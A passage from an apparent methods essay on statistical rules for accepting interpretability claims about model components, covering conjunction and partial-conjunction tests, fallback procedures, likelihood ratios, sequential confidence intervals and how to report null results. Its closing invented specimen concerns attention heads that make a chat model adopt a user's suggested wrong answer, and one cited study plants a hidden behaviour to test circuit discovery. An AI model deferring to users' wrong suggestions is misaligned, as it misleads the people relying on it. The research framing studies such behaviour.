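Averaging over the four kinds of intervention makes the rule less strict than its description suggests. A circuit that does nothing always meets the stability condition. If the language circuit also has no effect, the inactive circuit scores 0.5 when the four kinds are weighted equally. With the same weights, a circuit that meets every condition except necessity scores 0.75, so it passes if $\eta$ is 0.7. Long sets $\eta$ by running the procedure on placebo circuits (random ones, or ones built to predict surface cues) and choosing a value that few of them reach. This keeps out most placebos, but a circuit with most of the four properties may still pass. To require all four, a researcher would need a separate threshold for each.

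Long gives a protocol for future experiments and reports neither statistical power nor experimental results. The requirement to pass in every environment is also an all-must-pass rule, so its power falls as the number of languages grows. Suppose a true mechanism meets its conditions in 90% of interventions in each language, the threshold $\eta$ is 0.85, and the researcher runs 100 interventions per language. The probability that the observed score reaches the threshold in every language is 0.96 for one language, 0.85 for four and 0.67 for ten.

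The protocol would compare how many circuits triangulation accepts with how many other methods accept. If triangulation accepts fewer, the comparison cannot show whether it makes fewer false claims or misses more causes. Long concedes that triangulation may reject genuine circuits if the versions of a sentence differ in ways that affect the mechanism.

Stability is still the right requirement for some claims. Someone who says a circuit handles gender in general, not just in English, should have to test it in other languages, though a claim about English prompts doesn't need that test.

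Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes another demanding sequence. Researchers register a prediction in advance and test it blind on held-out models, then intervene at several doses with controls, then check the claim on unfamiliar data. If a claim must pass all three stages, the product rule applies to them as well. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, which suggests that strict rules will reject much of what researchers find.

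### Counting passes

In the search over 144 heads, with 3 real heads and tests that have a power of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, relaxing the rule by one test makes a large difference:

| Tests a head must pass | Chance that a real head passes | Real heads passing (of 3) | Irrelevant heads passing (of 141) | Share of passing heads that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.512 | 1.54 | 0.02 | 99% |
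| At least two | 0.896 | 2.69 | 1.02 | 72% |
| At least one | 0.992 | 2.98 | 20.1 | 13% |

Accepting heads that pass two of the three tests recovers more than one real head on average and lets in about one irrelevant head. The chance of finding no real heads falls from 11.6% to 0.1%. This is usually a good trade for a researcher who plans to retest the survivors on new prompts, since there are fewer than four of them. Accepting heads that pass any one test leaves about 23 survivors, of which 20 are irrelevant, so that rule can serve only as a first filter.

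The table again assumes that a head has either all the effects or none. If ten of the irrelevant heads really had two of the three effects, between six and seven of them would pass the two-of-three rule, compared with 0.3 under the all-must-pass rule. These passes are errors if the researcher claims all three effects, but not if the researcher claims only that a head has at least two.

### Testing for at least two effects

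The claim "at least two of three" has a formal counterpart, the partial conjunction test, which Benjamini and Heller (2008), in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*, introduced. As *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021) restates it, the analyst chooses a number $r$ between 1 and $n$ and tests the null hypothesis

$$H^{r/n}: \text{at most } r-1 \text{ of the } n \text{ effects are present.}$$

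Rejecting the null hypothesis that fewer than $r$ of the $n$ effects are present supports the claim that at least $r$ are. Setting $r = 1$ gives the global null from the brain-imaging dispute, and $r = n$ gives the conjunction null used in the all-must-pass rule. The 2021 paper uses the example of $n$ genetic studies, where the researcher wants to know whether a gene variant is associated with a trait in at least $r$ of them.

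Counting passes at the 5% level doesn't control the error rate for this claim. A head with a very large effect in one test is certain to pass it, and then needs to pass only one of the other two by chance. The probability of that is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%.

The usual correction sets aside the smallest p-value and tests whether the remaining two together show any effect. One way to combine them is Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value into a standard normal score $z$, adds the scores, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of scores. A head with all three effects then passes the "at least two" test with probability 0.92. With a simpler correction, which requires the second-smallest p-value to be below 0.025, the probability is 0.78.

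Suppose a head has p-values of 0.001 for patching, 0.03 for steering and 0.20 for ablation. The same results give three different answers to three questions:

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one effect is present | Stouffer's method on all three | 0.0004 |
| At least two are present | Stouffer's method on 0.03 and 0.20 | 0.027 |
| All three are present | The largest of the three | 0.20 |

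The middle claim does not identify which two effects the tests found. Different pairs point to different roles in the model, so the researcher still has to report the individual results.

### Why a combined p-value supports so little

The p-value of 0.0004 rejects only the global null, the hypothesis that the component has no effect in any of the three tests. Fisher's method, which combines p-values by multiplying them, has the same limitation. If patching gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other two tests give 0.50 each, Fisher's combined p-value is 0.0017, even though only patching found evidence of an effect.

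In *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations*, Ristl, Urach and colleagues (2019) make the same point about drug trials and add that the separate effects may differ in size or even direction. They still consider the loss of detail acceptable in some rare diseases, which have too few patients to test each outcome separately.

The method also has to match the expected pattern of effects. Sum-based statistics are powerful when several effects point the same way, but statistics based on the largest result do better when one strong effect is likely. A sum is therefore a good choice for a head that is either fully involved or irrelevant. If a head has a complete backup, ablating it has no effect, so including the ablation result only adds noise to the sum.

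A combined p-value is therefore suitable for screening. Correcting the all-must-pass rule for 144 heads leaves almost no power, a problem that a related procedure called ScreenMin addresses. Statisticians developed ScreenMin for searches among many possible mediators, variables through which a cause might influence an outcome. Each candidate has to pass two tests. ScreenMin first keeps the candidates whose smaller p-value is below a screening threshold, then tests their larger p-values, correcting only for the number of candidates kept. *On optimal two-stage testing of multiple mediators* (2020) applies such two-stage procedures to possible links between eating fish and colorectal adenoma, a growth in the bowel.

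With two tests of the size used above and a screening threshold of 0.005, about four of the 144 heads would remain after screening. A head with a real effect would then pass with a probability of about 0.34, compared with 0.03 if the correction covered all 144. The original guarantee against false positives is asymptotic, meaning it holds only as the numbers grow large. The 2020 paper examines how the threshold affects the error rate in finite samples.

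### Keeping a weaker claim in reserve

The all-must-pass rule supports no claim when one test fails, even if the other two gave overwhelming results. *Fallback tests for co-primary endpoints* (Ristl, Frommlet and colleagues, 2016) describes tests that may still accept some of the individual effects in that case, while limiting the total chance of accepting any effect that is absent. These tests accept the full claim whenever the all-must-pass rule does, so they lose no power.

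Hochberg's procedure, a standard method for multiple tests, works this way. For three p-values and an overall error rate of 5%, the steps are:

1. If the largest p-value is at most 0.05, claim all three effects.
2. Otherwise, if the second-largest is at most 0.025, claim the two effects with the smallest p-values.
3. Otherwise, if the smallest is at most 0.0167, claim that effect alone.

Under the fallback, a head that has all three effects, tested at the power used throughout, ends with all three claimed 51% of the time, two 29%, one 15% and none 4%. Almost half of such heads would end with no supported claim under the standard rule.

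Unlike a partial conjunction test, the procedure identifies which effects it accepts. In the example with p-values of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.20, it accepts only patching, because 0.03 is above the cut-off of 0.025. The results support the claim that there are at least two effects, but not the claim that steering in particular has one.

Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation. In slides published by the European Medicines Agency, Ristl presents a version for two outcomes that limits the error rate whatever the correlation between the tests, provided the test statistics follow a normal or t-distribution. Ristl notes that a fallback is especially important in small samples, where the main claim is likely to fail.

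*Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* suggests another way to compensate for a strict rule. It calls the behaviour of trials with co-primary endpoints "punitive" and proposes, among other things, that regulators count such a trial as more than one ordinary trial when deciding how much replication to require. An interpretability researcher could similarly require a replication for a head that passed two tests but not for one that passed three.

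### Weighing each result by its likelihood ratio

Counting gives every test the same weight, although tests differ in how much they reveal. A likelihood ratio measures this directly. It is the probability of a result if the head is real, divided by its probability if the head is irrelevant:

$$\text{pass: } \frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16, \qquad \text{fail: } \frac{0.20}{0.95} \approx 0.21.$$

If the tests are independent, the researcher multiplies the prior odds by each test's likelihood ratio. With 3 real heads among 144, the prior odds that a given head is real are 3 to 141.

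| Results | Combined factor | Probability that the head is real |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 4,096 | 99% |
| Two passes, one fail | 53.9 | 53% |
| One pass, two fails | 0.71 | 1.5% |
| Three fails | 0.009 | 0.02% |

Under the two-of-three rule, heads in the first two rows get the same verdict, although one group is almost certainly real and the other has about a 50% chance of being real. Under the all-must-pass rule, heads in the second and last rows get the same verdict, although their probabilities of being real differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

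The calculation can also account for each test's power. Suppose patching and steering succeed and ablation fails. If the ablation test has a power of 0.50, its failure multiplies the odds by 0.53 instead of 0.21, and the probability that the head causes the behaviour is 74%. If its power is 0.95, the factor is 0.05 and the probability drops to 22%.

Using the size of each result, and not just whether the test passed, improves the estimate further. Given the effect size assumed here, a p-value of 0.055 is 2.4 times as likely for a real head as for an irrelevant one. If a head has passed two tests, the probability that it is real is 93% after a p-value of 0.055 in the third test, and 20% after a p-value of 0.50. Every rule that only counts passes treats both results as failures.

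The answers depend on assumptions the researcher has to supply. If 10 of the 144 heads cause the behaviour, a head that passes two tests and fails one has an 80% chance of being one of them. If only one head causes it, that chance falls to 27%. The power of each test is also unknown until someone measures it on positive controls.

The calculation also covers only the hypotheses included in it. Suppose that besides the 3 real heads, 10 others have patching and steering effects but no ablation effect because each has a backup. A head that passes patching and steering but fails ablation then has a 90% chance of being one of those ten, a 6% chance of having all three effects and a 5% chance of being irrelevant. Changing the weights can't correct the earlier figure of 53%, because the original hypotheses didn't include backups, the structural cause of the disagreement between the tests.

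### Why overlapping evidence makes the result overconfident

Multiplying the factors treats the tests as independent evidence. In the extreme case, the researcher runs what amounts to one test three times, for example by relabelling resample ablation as noising on the same prompts. Three passes then multiply the odds by 16, not by the 4,096 that multiplying the factors gives, and the probability that the head is real is 25% rather than 99%.

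Even a small overlap between the tests' false positives can greatly weaken the combined evidence. Suppose one irrelevant head in a hundred passes all three tests for a shared reason, perhaps because any interference with it disrupts the model. Each test can still have a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, so checking the tests separately would not reveal the overlap. But about 1.4 irrelevant heads now pass all three tests, alongside 1.5 real ones, and the probability that a head with three passes is real falls from 99% to 52%.

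The all-must-pass rule has the same problem, since the same 1.4 heads pass it. Its guarantee of 5% per head still holds, but the stated probability of 99% is wrong, so a researcher who reports a probability has more to justify.

It is better to estimate one factor for each combination of test results. If 51% of positive controls and 1% of matched controls pass all three tests, the factor for three passes is about 51, even if the tests depend on each other. This method requires many controls, and the positive controls have to resemble the components under study.

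### Trying the whole rule on empty candidates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) develops this idea for scientific claims in general. It measures how often an acceptance rule passes candidates known to be empty (the null acceptance rate) and candidates known to be genuine (the positive acceptance rate). It also measures how often an independent test supports the candidates that passed (the consequence agreement rate).

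An example from physics shows that an empty candidate can easily pass a test. The test accepts a simplified description of a system if its variables predict their own future. A description that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, but a second test, which checks whether the description preserves chosen observable quantities, rejected it on all of them. On constructed systems with known answers, the two tests together accepted all 24 genuine descriptions and none of 72 empty ones. Only 17 of 24 passed when the candidates were estimated from data, which shows that imperfect candidates can fail accurate tests.

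The interpretability experiment used sparse-autoencoder features from two layers in each of two small Pythia language models. A feature passed the first test, enrichment, if it was active on a particular next word more than four times as often as that word's frequency would predict. All 16 empty features failed. The researchers then ablated strongly enriched features and checked whether the model's predictions of the associated word got worse by more than its other predictions did.

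Ablation supported a causal role for 45% of the 405 enriched features that could be compared with controls. It supported one for only 0.5% of the controls, which were features with similar activity but a different associated word. The gap is about 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 29 to 58. Enrichment is therefore evidence of a causal role, but more than half of the enriched features failed the ablation test.

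Missed effects explain little of that shortfall, at least where the researchers could check. In the two layers of the smaller model, ablation detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. Correcting for that sensitivity raises the 40% only to 44%. The correction may be too small, because the positive controls were directions calculated to affect the word, which are probably easier to detect than learned features. In the larger model, the positive controls often had the wrong relative effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

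The researchers also tried switching each feature on where it is normally silent, a form of steering. This test supported 65% of the features. A rule that accepts a feature if either test supports it would accept 70%, and a rule that requires both would accept 40%, if the figures cover the same features. If the two tests' results were independent, these rules would accept 81% and 29%, so the tests tend to agree. Some of this agreement would be expected if certain features have both effects and others have neither, so it doesn't measure how far the tests' errors overlap.

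This kind of calibration needs more empty candidates than researchers usually test. A rule that rejects all sixteen empty candidates in a test could still have a null acceptance rate as high as 17%. At that rate, a search over 141 irrelevant heads would produce about 24 false passes. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 empty candidates with no passes. The candidates must also include components with only part of the claimed role, because random directions will not reveal whether the rule wrongly accepts such components.

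### Looking at the results before the experiment ends

All the error rates so far are for tests where the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. In practice, people check results as they arrive and stop when the results look convincing. Checking an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points raises its false-positive rate to about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a remedy from sequential statistics. The researcher first defines the quantity to estimate, which is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a named distribution of prompts and a named distribution of interventions. After each run, the method computes an interval for that average, and these intervals form a confidence sequence. With a probability of at least 95%, every interval contains the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time without losing this guarantee.

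The simplest version makes the intervals wide. After 2,000 runs, the margin is 0.070 on either side, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval at a sample size fixed in advance. A more efficient version treats the data as a series of bets against each possible value $m$ of the average:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big).$$

Here $B_t$ is the score on run $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is a stake chosen using earlier runs. The capital $K$ starts at 1. If $m$ is the true average, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the interval excludes every value of $m$ for which the capital has reached 20.

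Asiaee applied both versions to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, patching circuits of 3 to 13 heads from clean into corrupted prompts and measuring how much of the behaviour returned. The average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every circuit. To establish that the 13-head circuit's recovery was at least 0.90, the betting method needed 102 runs and the simple method needed 1,875. In a simulation of repeated checking, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of cases. Asiaee describes this as meeting the nominal level, although 93% would fall short of the 95% used in the other experiments.

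The researcher may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. A plain average would then be biased, so the method draws some interventions from the original distribution $\Pi$ and some from the targeted one, and weights each result by how much the targeting changed its probability:

$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

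With $\alpha = 0.3$, no result has a weight above 1.43. Targeting helps find failures, but it can make a good explanation slower to confirm. In one image-recognition network, confirming a fidelity of 0.90 took 131 runs with targeting and 64 without.

The main benefit for a battery of tests is that a researcher can extend the weakest test after seeing its result. If ablation is inconclusive after 155 prompts, the researcher can run another 500 without invalidating the error rate. Many failures caused by noise would become passes with the extra prompts. Searching 144 heads still requires a correction, which raises the capital needed from 20 to 2,880. If the capital grows by a steady percentage per run, reaching 2,880 takes about 2.7 times as many runs as reaching 20.

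The scores have to lie between 0 and 1, so Asiaee sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This can make an irrelevant head look slightly useful. If its recovery varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, setting the negative values to 0 raises the average to 0.08, which will be statistically distinguishable from zero given enough runs. A head's score should therefore be compared with those of matched controls scored in the same way, rather than with zero. Asiaee also stresses that the method addresses only estimation and cannot show that the chosen score captures the causal structure of interest.

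### Grades instead of a single verdict

Graded schemes record how far the evidence for a claim has progressed. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for assessing claims that a model component implements a computation, uses five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. The page on the triangulated tier has no named author, and the figures in the site's worked verdicts are illustrations of the format, not measurements.

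The lower tiers in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* cover incomplete evidence. A claim is "causally suggestive" if ablation weakens the behaviour but nobody has tested whether restoring the component brings it back. This wording favours partial causes that ablation can detect. A duplicate component that passes patching but fails ablation doesn't meet the tier's stated minimum, even though there is causal evidence for it.

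For Long, "triangulated" means applying the same tests in several environments. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* instead requires different methods whose assumptions don't overlap, so that the claim survives if one method turns out to be flawed. Under this standard, agreement between mean ablation and resample ablation is closer to a replication than to independent support. If researchers later discover a hidden assumption that the methods share, the claim drops a tier. This is a sensible way to handle overlapping evidence, though it relies on someone noticing the overlap.

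The same tier uses the "robust core" of a circuit, meaning the components that every method found. This applies an all-must-pass rule to the search methods, so if three independent searches each find 80% of the true components, the core contains only about half of them. The framework separately records the components that only some methods found.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* argues for tiers over a continuous score because a score such as 0.73 would imply more precision than the evidence supports. A little overlap lowers the result of the likelihood calculation from 99% to 52%, which supports this argument. But tiers also discard information, since two claims in the same tier may rest on tests with powers of 0.95 and 0.30.

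*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes using explicit logical rules to assign grades from A to E, so that others can check how the evidence led to each grade. It mentions Dempster-Shafer theory as an alternative, which lets evidence support a group of explanations without dividing the support among them. This is useful when a test result is consistent with two different roles.

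For example, suppose a head could have one of three roles: irrelevant, sole route to the behaviour, or backed up by another head. A failed ablation might give a weight of 0.7 to "irrelevant or backed up" and leave 0.3 uncommitted. A successful patch might give 0.8 to "sole route or backed up" and leave 0.2 uncommitted. Only "backed up" is compatible with both results, so it receives $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. The disagreement between the tests therefore supports a particular role, whereas a pass rule would have recorded only a failure. These weights are invented, and multiplying them again assumes that the evidence is independent.

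### Do weaker rules invite overclaiming?

An objection to all these alternatives is that researchers will use the easier rule but still report the stronger claim. Interpretability papers already tend to overclaim. A pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims for wording that allows a stronger causal reading than the method supports. The average rate of such wording was 64% in 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35% in 7 applied papers. The study warns against treating these rates as evidence that the findings are wrong, because they measure only how the claims were worded.

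Another audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), found that none of ten papers had a dedicated section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Many offered measures such as faithfulness or ablation effects as causal evidence without stating the assumptions under which those measures would support a causal claim.

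A strict pass rule doesn't cure this. A component can pass every test on one set of prompts, and its discoverer can still describe it as the model's mechanism for the behaviour in general. The more direct remedy is to fix the wording that goes with each rule:

| Rule | Chance that a head with all three effects passes | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests succeed | 0.51 | The head has all three effects |
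| Partial conjunction, two of three (Stouffer) | 0.92 | The head has at least two of the effects |
| Combined p-value (Stouffer) | 0.996 | The head has at least one of the effects |
| Fallback test (Hochberg) | 0.51 for the full claim, 0.96 for at least one effect | The head has the effects that the procedure accepts |

A researcher can choose how many effects to claim after seeing the results, without increasing the risk of a false claim, if the tests are done in order. The researcher first tests for at least one effect, then for at least two, then for all three, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Claiming too many effects would require rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. The head with p-values of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.20 passes the first two tests and fails the third, so the supported claim is that it has at least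 two effects.

The guarantee covers only the claim that was tested, and people may still misstate that claim later. The brain-imaging researchers who misread their conjunction tests, for example, had used a valid procedure. Lin and Liu's proposed disclosures would make such misreadings easier to catch, because authors would have to say whether the claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail.

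## How to report that no component passed

If the pass rule requires a component to succeed on every test, often no candidate will pass even when a single component causes the behaviour. Readers therefore need to know how likely the experiment was to detect such a component if there was one.

### How far an empty result should lower belief

Let $p$ be the probability, before the experiment, that one of the candidates causes the behaviour, and let $J$ be the joint power of the tests. If there is no such component, the result is empty, ignoring false passes. If there is one, the result is empty with probability $1 - J$. Bayes' rule then gives

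$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{p\,(1-J)}{p\,(1-J) + (1-p)}.$$

If a cause was as likely as not beforehand, the probability changes as follows:

| Situation | Joint power | Probability of a cause after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests with a power of 0.80 each | 0.51 | 33% |
| Three stronger tests | 0.90 | 9% |
| Three tests at 0.80, then corrected for 144 heads | 0.006 | 49.8% |
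| Three tests at 0.80, but a backup hides the ablation effect | 0.03 | 49% |

When no component passes, the result is fairly strong evidence that none of the tested components causes the behaviour if joint power, the chance that a true cause passes every test, is 0.90. Correcting for 144 heads lowers that power so much that the result is almost no evidence. It is also almost no evidence against a component with a complete backup, meaning another component that fully takes over when the first is ablated.

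What a researcher should conclude also depends on their prior confidence and on how many causal heads they expected. With a joint power of 0.51, a researcher who began 80% confident that a cause existed should still be 66% confident after no component passes. If the alternative to "no cause" is three causal heads instead of one, the same result lowers 50% confidence in a cause to about 10%, because all three heads would have to fail the tests.

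### Four explanations and how to separate them

When no component passes, it may be because no candidate plays any part in the behaviour. There are also four common alternative explanations, and more than one can apply.

| Explanation | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is spread over many components | Intervene on groups, and compare them with random groups of the same size | A group has a clear effect although its members do not |
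| The experimenter tested the wrong unit | Repeat the tests on a finer unit, such as a feature, or a coarser one, such as a layer | A unit of another size passes |
| The tests were too weak | Run the same tests on positive controls | Known causes often fail as well |
| The pass rule was too strict | Look at the results test by test | Candidates pass most tests or miss narrowly |

Examining the results test by test is a natural first step because it requires no new experiment. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested whether the internal difference between two operations, such as "next" and "previous", also works when copied from numbers to letters. A candidate had to succeed on 12 measurements, after a correction for all 36 candidates. One candidate's largest p-value was 0.0029, which the correction raised to 0.097, so it failed.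 But 30 of the 36 candidates had never reached the causal test, because the model did not perform the underlying task well enough. Correcting for only the six that did would have given about 0.009. Shan was right to apply the stricter correction, having fixed it in advance, but a reader who sees only "failed" would not know how much the result depended on that choice.

Intervening on groups of components can also show how the behaviour is spread across them. Suppose twelve heads each add 0.10 to the logit difference. With 155 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.5, an ablation test would detect a given head only 21% of the time, but ablating all twelve would lower the metric by 1.2 if their effects add up. If two heads back each other up, only ablating both has a large effect. Comparing the group's effect with the sum of its members' effects helps to distinguish many small contributions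 from redundancy. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that, in small two- and three-layer transformers with at least two heads of the type under study, disrupting all attention heads together tended to have a stronger effect than disrupting one at a time.

Negative results on small groups of components are weak evidence that a mechanism is spread across the network. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied a model of gene activity with 324 attention heads. The model's score for predicting the effects of genetic changes stayed at 0.703 or 0.704 when the researchers flattened the attention of the five or ten top-ranked heads, and when they zeroed the output of up to three MLP layers. The paper attributes this to redundancy across the network. The results are evidence against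 a few dominant heads, but the score would also have stayed the same if no intervention could change it. If removing a larger group lowered the score, that would be evidence for a spread-out mechanism.

Testing a unit that is too large or too small can hide an effect. If a head carries one signal that raises the metric by 0.5 and another that lowers it by 0.5, ablating the whole head leaves the metric unchanged, while testing each signal's direction separately would reveal both effects. In Qwen, single layers were too small a unit: editing one almost never flipped a sign, but editing two together did.

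In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), the researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a chosen set of learned units, so they knew the right answer. Ablating the whole set removed the behaviour on every held-out prompt, but keeping only that set reproduced it in two of eleven models. Requiring both tests to succeed would have meant rejecting the planted set in the other nine. Yet in all eleven models the search could verify a circuit made entirely of planted units. The researchers take this as a sign of redundancy, with several equivalent circuits in the same model.

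### Showing that the tests could have succeeded

A report that no component passed should include positive controls, which run the same tests on a known cause, because readers can't judge the result without knowing whether the tests can detect a real cause. Huang applies the same conditions to null ablation results as to positive ones: an intervention in the right place, a metric that is not already at its limit, and matched controls on new data. A positive control checks much of this at once, because a misplaced intervention or a metric at its limit would usually make the known cause fail too.

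*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used two such checks. Eight language models had to say whether someone had altered their internal activity, and none did better than chance. A ninth model, fine-tuned to report such changes, classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, so the measurement worked. A simple classifier detected the changes from the activations of the two models examined most closely, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, so there was something to detect. But a control that scores 100% shows only that the test can detect a near-perfect ability. Researchers need controls about as strong as they expect the candidates to be to find out whether the test can detect a weak one.

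The controls should also go through the whole pass rule, because success rates on the individual tests don't determine how often a component that does cause the behaviour would pass all of them. The report has to distinguish components that failed a test from components that were never given it. In Shan's final stage, 33 of 36 candidates did not pass, but only three of those 33 had undergone the causal test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* started with 600 features and excluded 191 because the concept they were meant to track occurred too rarely in the test data. Counting those 191 as failures would have made the features look less causal than the evidence warranted.

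### "No effect found" and "effect shown to be small"

A non-significant result may be compatible with a large effect as well as with none. To claim that an effect is small, a researcher first has to choose the smallest effect of interest, $\delta$, and then show that the data exclude anything that large. The usual method is an equivalence test made of two one-sided tests, with the null hypotheses

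$$H_0^-: \mu \le -\delta, \qquad H_0^+: \mu \ge \delta.$$

The researcher must reject both one-sided null hypotheses, so an equivalence test is itself an intersection-union test, and its p-value is the larger of the two. Testing each hypothesis at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses this procedure to compare two kinds of probe across ten models, with a margin of ±0.03, twice an empirical tolerance of 0.015 for differences between layers.

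With the threshold of 0.36 and the standard deviation of 1.5 used earlier, ablating a head could give any of these results:

| Average drop | Prompts | 90% interval | Effect found? | Shown to be smaller than 0.36? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 | −0.15 to 0.55 | No | No |
| 0.05 | 600 | −0.05 to 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 0.15 | 600 | 0.05 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes |

The experimenter learns little from 50 prompts. An average drop of 0.15 on 600 prompts is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard, so whether an effect exists and whether it is large enough to matter are separate questions. Even when a small effect is well established, that finding applies only to the intervention used.

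A claim that every head has a small effect also requires all the tests to succeed. If no head has any effect, about 107 prompts give an 80% chance of showing that a given head's ablation effect is below 0.36. For the same chance of showing this for all 144 heads, about 370 prompts per head are needed if the tests are independent. An experiment designed to find causes may therefore be too small to support the claim that there are none.

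Some studies report the smallest margin that the data exclude, without fixing one in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of language models that score research proposals. Giving both versions the same background facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. The paper reports that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more, and also gives the smallest effect that each comparison could detect with 80% power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this is about 2.8 standard errors, which would be about 0.14 here. Both numbers help readers who have their own idea of what counts as small. But a margin calculated from the results can't serve as a pass-or-fail test, because the results will always meet it.

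A tight bound on an effect means little if the metric could not have changed. In Ferrara's test, the models' reports separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and the equivalence test put the advantage below 0.0015. However, one of the two models gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored. Its stated confidence did differ between the runs (AUROC 0.647), so a tight bound on one metric does not rule out an effect on another.

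### Why observed power adds nothing

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the test's power from the effect they just measured. *The corruption of power* (Berg, Christensen and Ried‐Larsen, 2023) describes this as an old and widely criticised habit, usually meant to show that the sample was too small.

The calculation only restates the p-value. In the power formula used earlier, replacing the true effect with the measured one turns $\delta\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ into the test statistic $z$, so

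$$\text{observed power} = \Phi(z - 1.645).$$

The p-value determines $z$, which determines the observed power. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%. In this test, p-values of 0.20 and 0.50 always give 21% and 5%. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below 50%, whether the experiment was weak or the effect was absent. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* calls the use of observed power fundamentally flawed for the same reason.

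Power is informative when the effect size is chosen independently of the measured effect, for example as the smallest effect of interest. With 50 prompts, an ablation test has a power of 0.52 to detect a true drop of 0.36, regardless of the measured drop.

### Three failures reported as failures

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a model's activations to judge whether a case breaks a regulation. Before running any experiments, they committed to requiring that the detector beat the best of several trivial baselines, such as word frequencies or a direction for positive sentiment, in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains, but it did so in only 11.

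An earlier count had given 13. The code had left out the sentiment baseline, and one domain had passed only because of a rounding error at the significance threshold. Sadhu and colleagues corrected both errors, although this turned a pass into a failure, and published the results for every domain.

They also explain seven of the nine misses. Three domains had at most 36 test pairs, two had baselines too close to perfect to leave much room for improvement, and two passed until the sentiment baseline was restored. They have no such explanation for the other two, GDPR and fundamental rights. Their table suggests a third unexplained miss, the domain for the platform X, because it had 100 test pairs and its strongest baseline scored 0.928 using word frequencies, not sentiment. Readers can notice this only because they included the full table.

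In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* the detector fell one domain short of the bar. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) report a much clearer failure in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They asked whether a reasoning model can stop early once it gives the same provisional answer several times in a row, and tested 3,520 versions of this rule against three acceptance criteria. The most cautious criterion allowed a loss of 1 percentage point in accuracy and required a 10% saving in tokens. No version met any of the criteria on the data reserved for selection. Mo and colleagues had promised in advance that if no version met a criterion, they would report that as the finding and not relax the criterion.

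Mo and colleagues report enough detail for readers to judge the result. Only 40 versions stayed within the 1-point limit, and none of them saved more than 0.2% of tokens. The first version to save 10% lost 2.66 points. A different method, based on the model's confidence, passed all three gates, so it was possible to pass them. On the most cautious gate, it lost 0.33 points and saved 28.2%. How close the versions came to passing depends on how the results are averaged. If every problem counts equally, still no version passes, but the best cautious version comes close to the required saving. Mo and colleagues also report that 478 versions cleared a gate on the training data, so researchers without a separate selection set could have announced a success.

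Shan reports that one stage of the study stopped before any causal test because the model did not perform the required symbolic operations reliably enough. In a screen of 720 samples, the model gave exactly the right answer 60.56% of the time, and only 11 of 36 combinations of task and wording met the standard. This result is not evidence for or against any component, because the experiment never intervened on one.

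### A specimen report

The following case and its numbers are invented. A team wants to know whether any of six attention heads makes a chat model adopt a wrong answer the user suggested.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour metric | Logit of the suggested answer minus logit of the right answer; average 3.6 |
| Candidates | The six heads ranked highest by a gradient-based estimate on 200 separate prompts |
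| Tests | Mean ablation, patching and steering, each on 155 new prompts and measured relative to matched control heads |
| Pass rule | The 90% interval must lie above zero on all three tests, with no correction for the number of heads |
| When the team fixed the rule | 2 March; the first test ran on 9 March |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.36, or 10% of the average metric |
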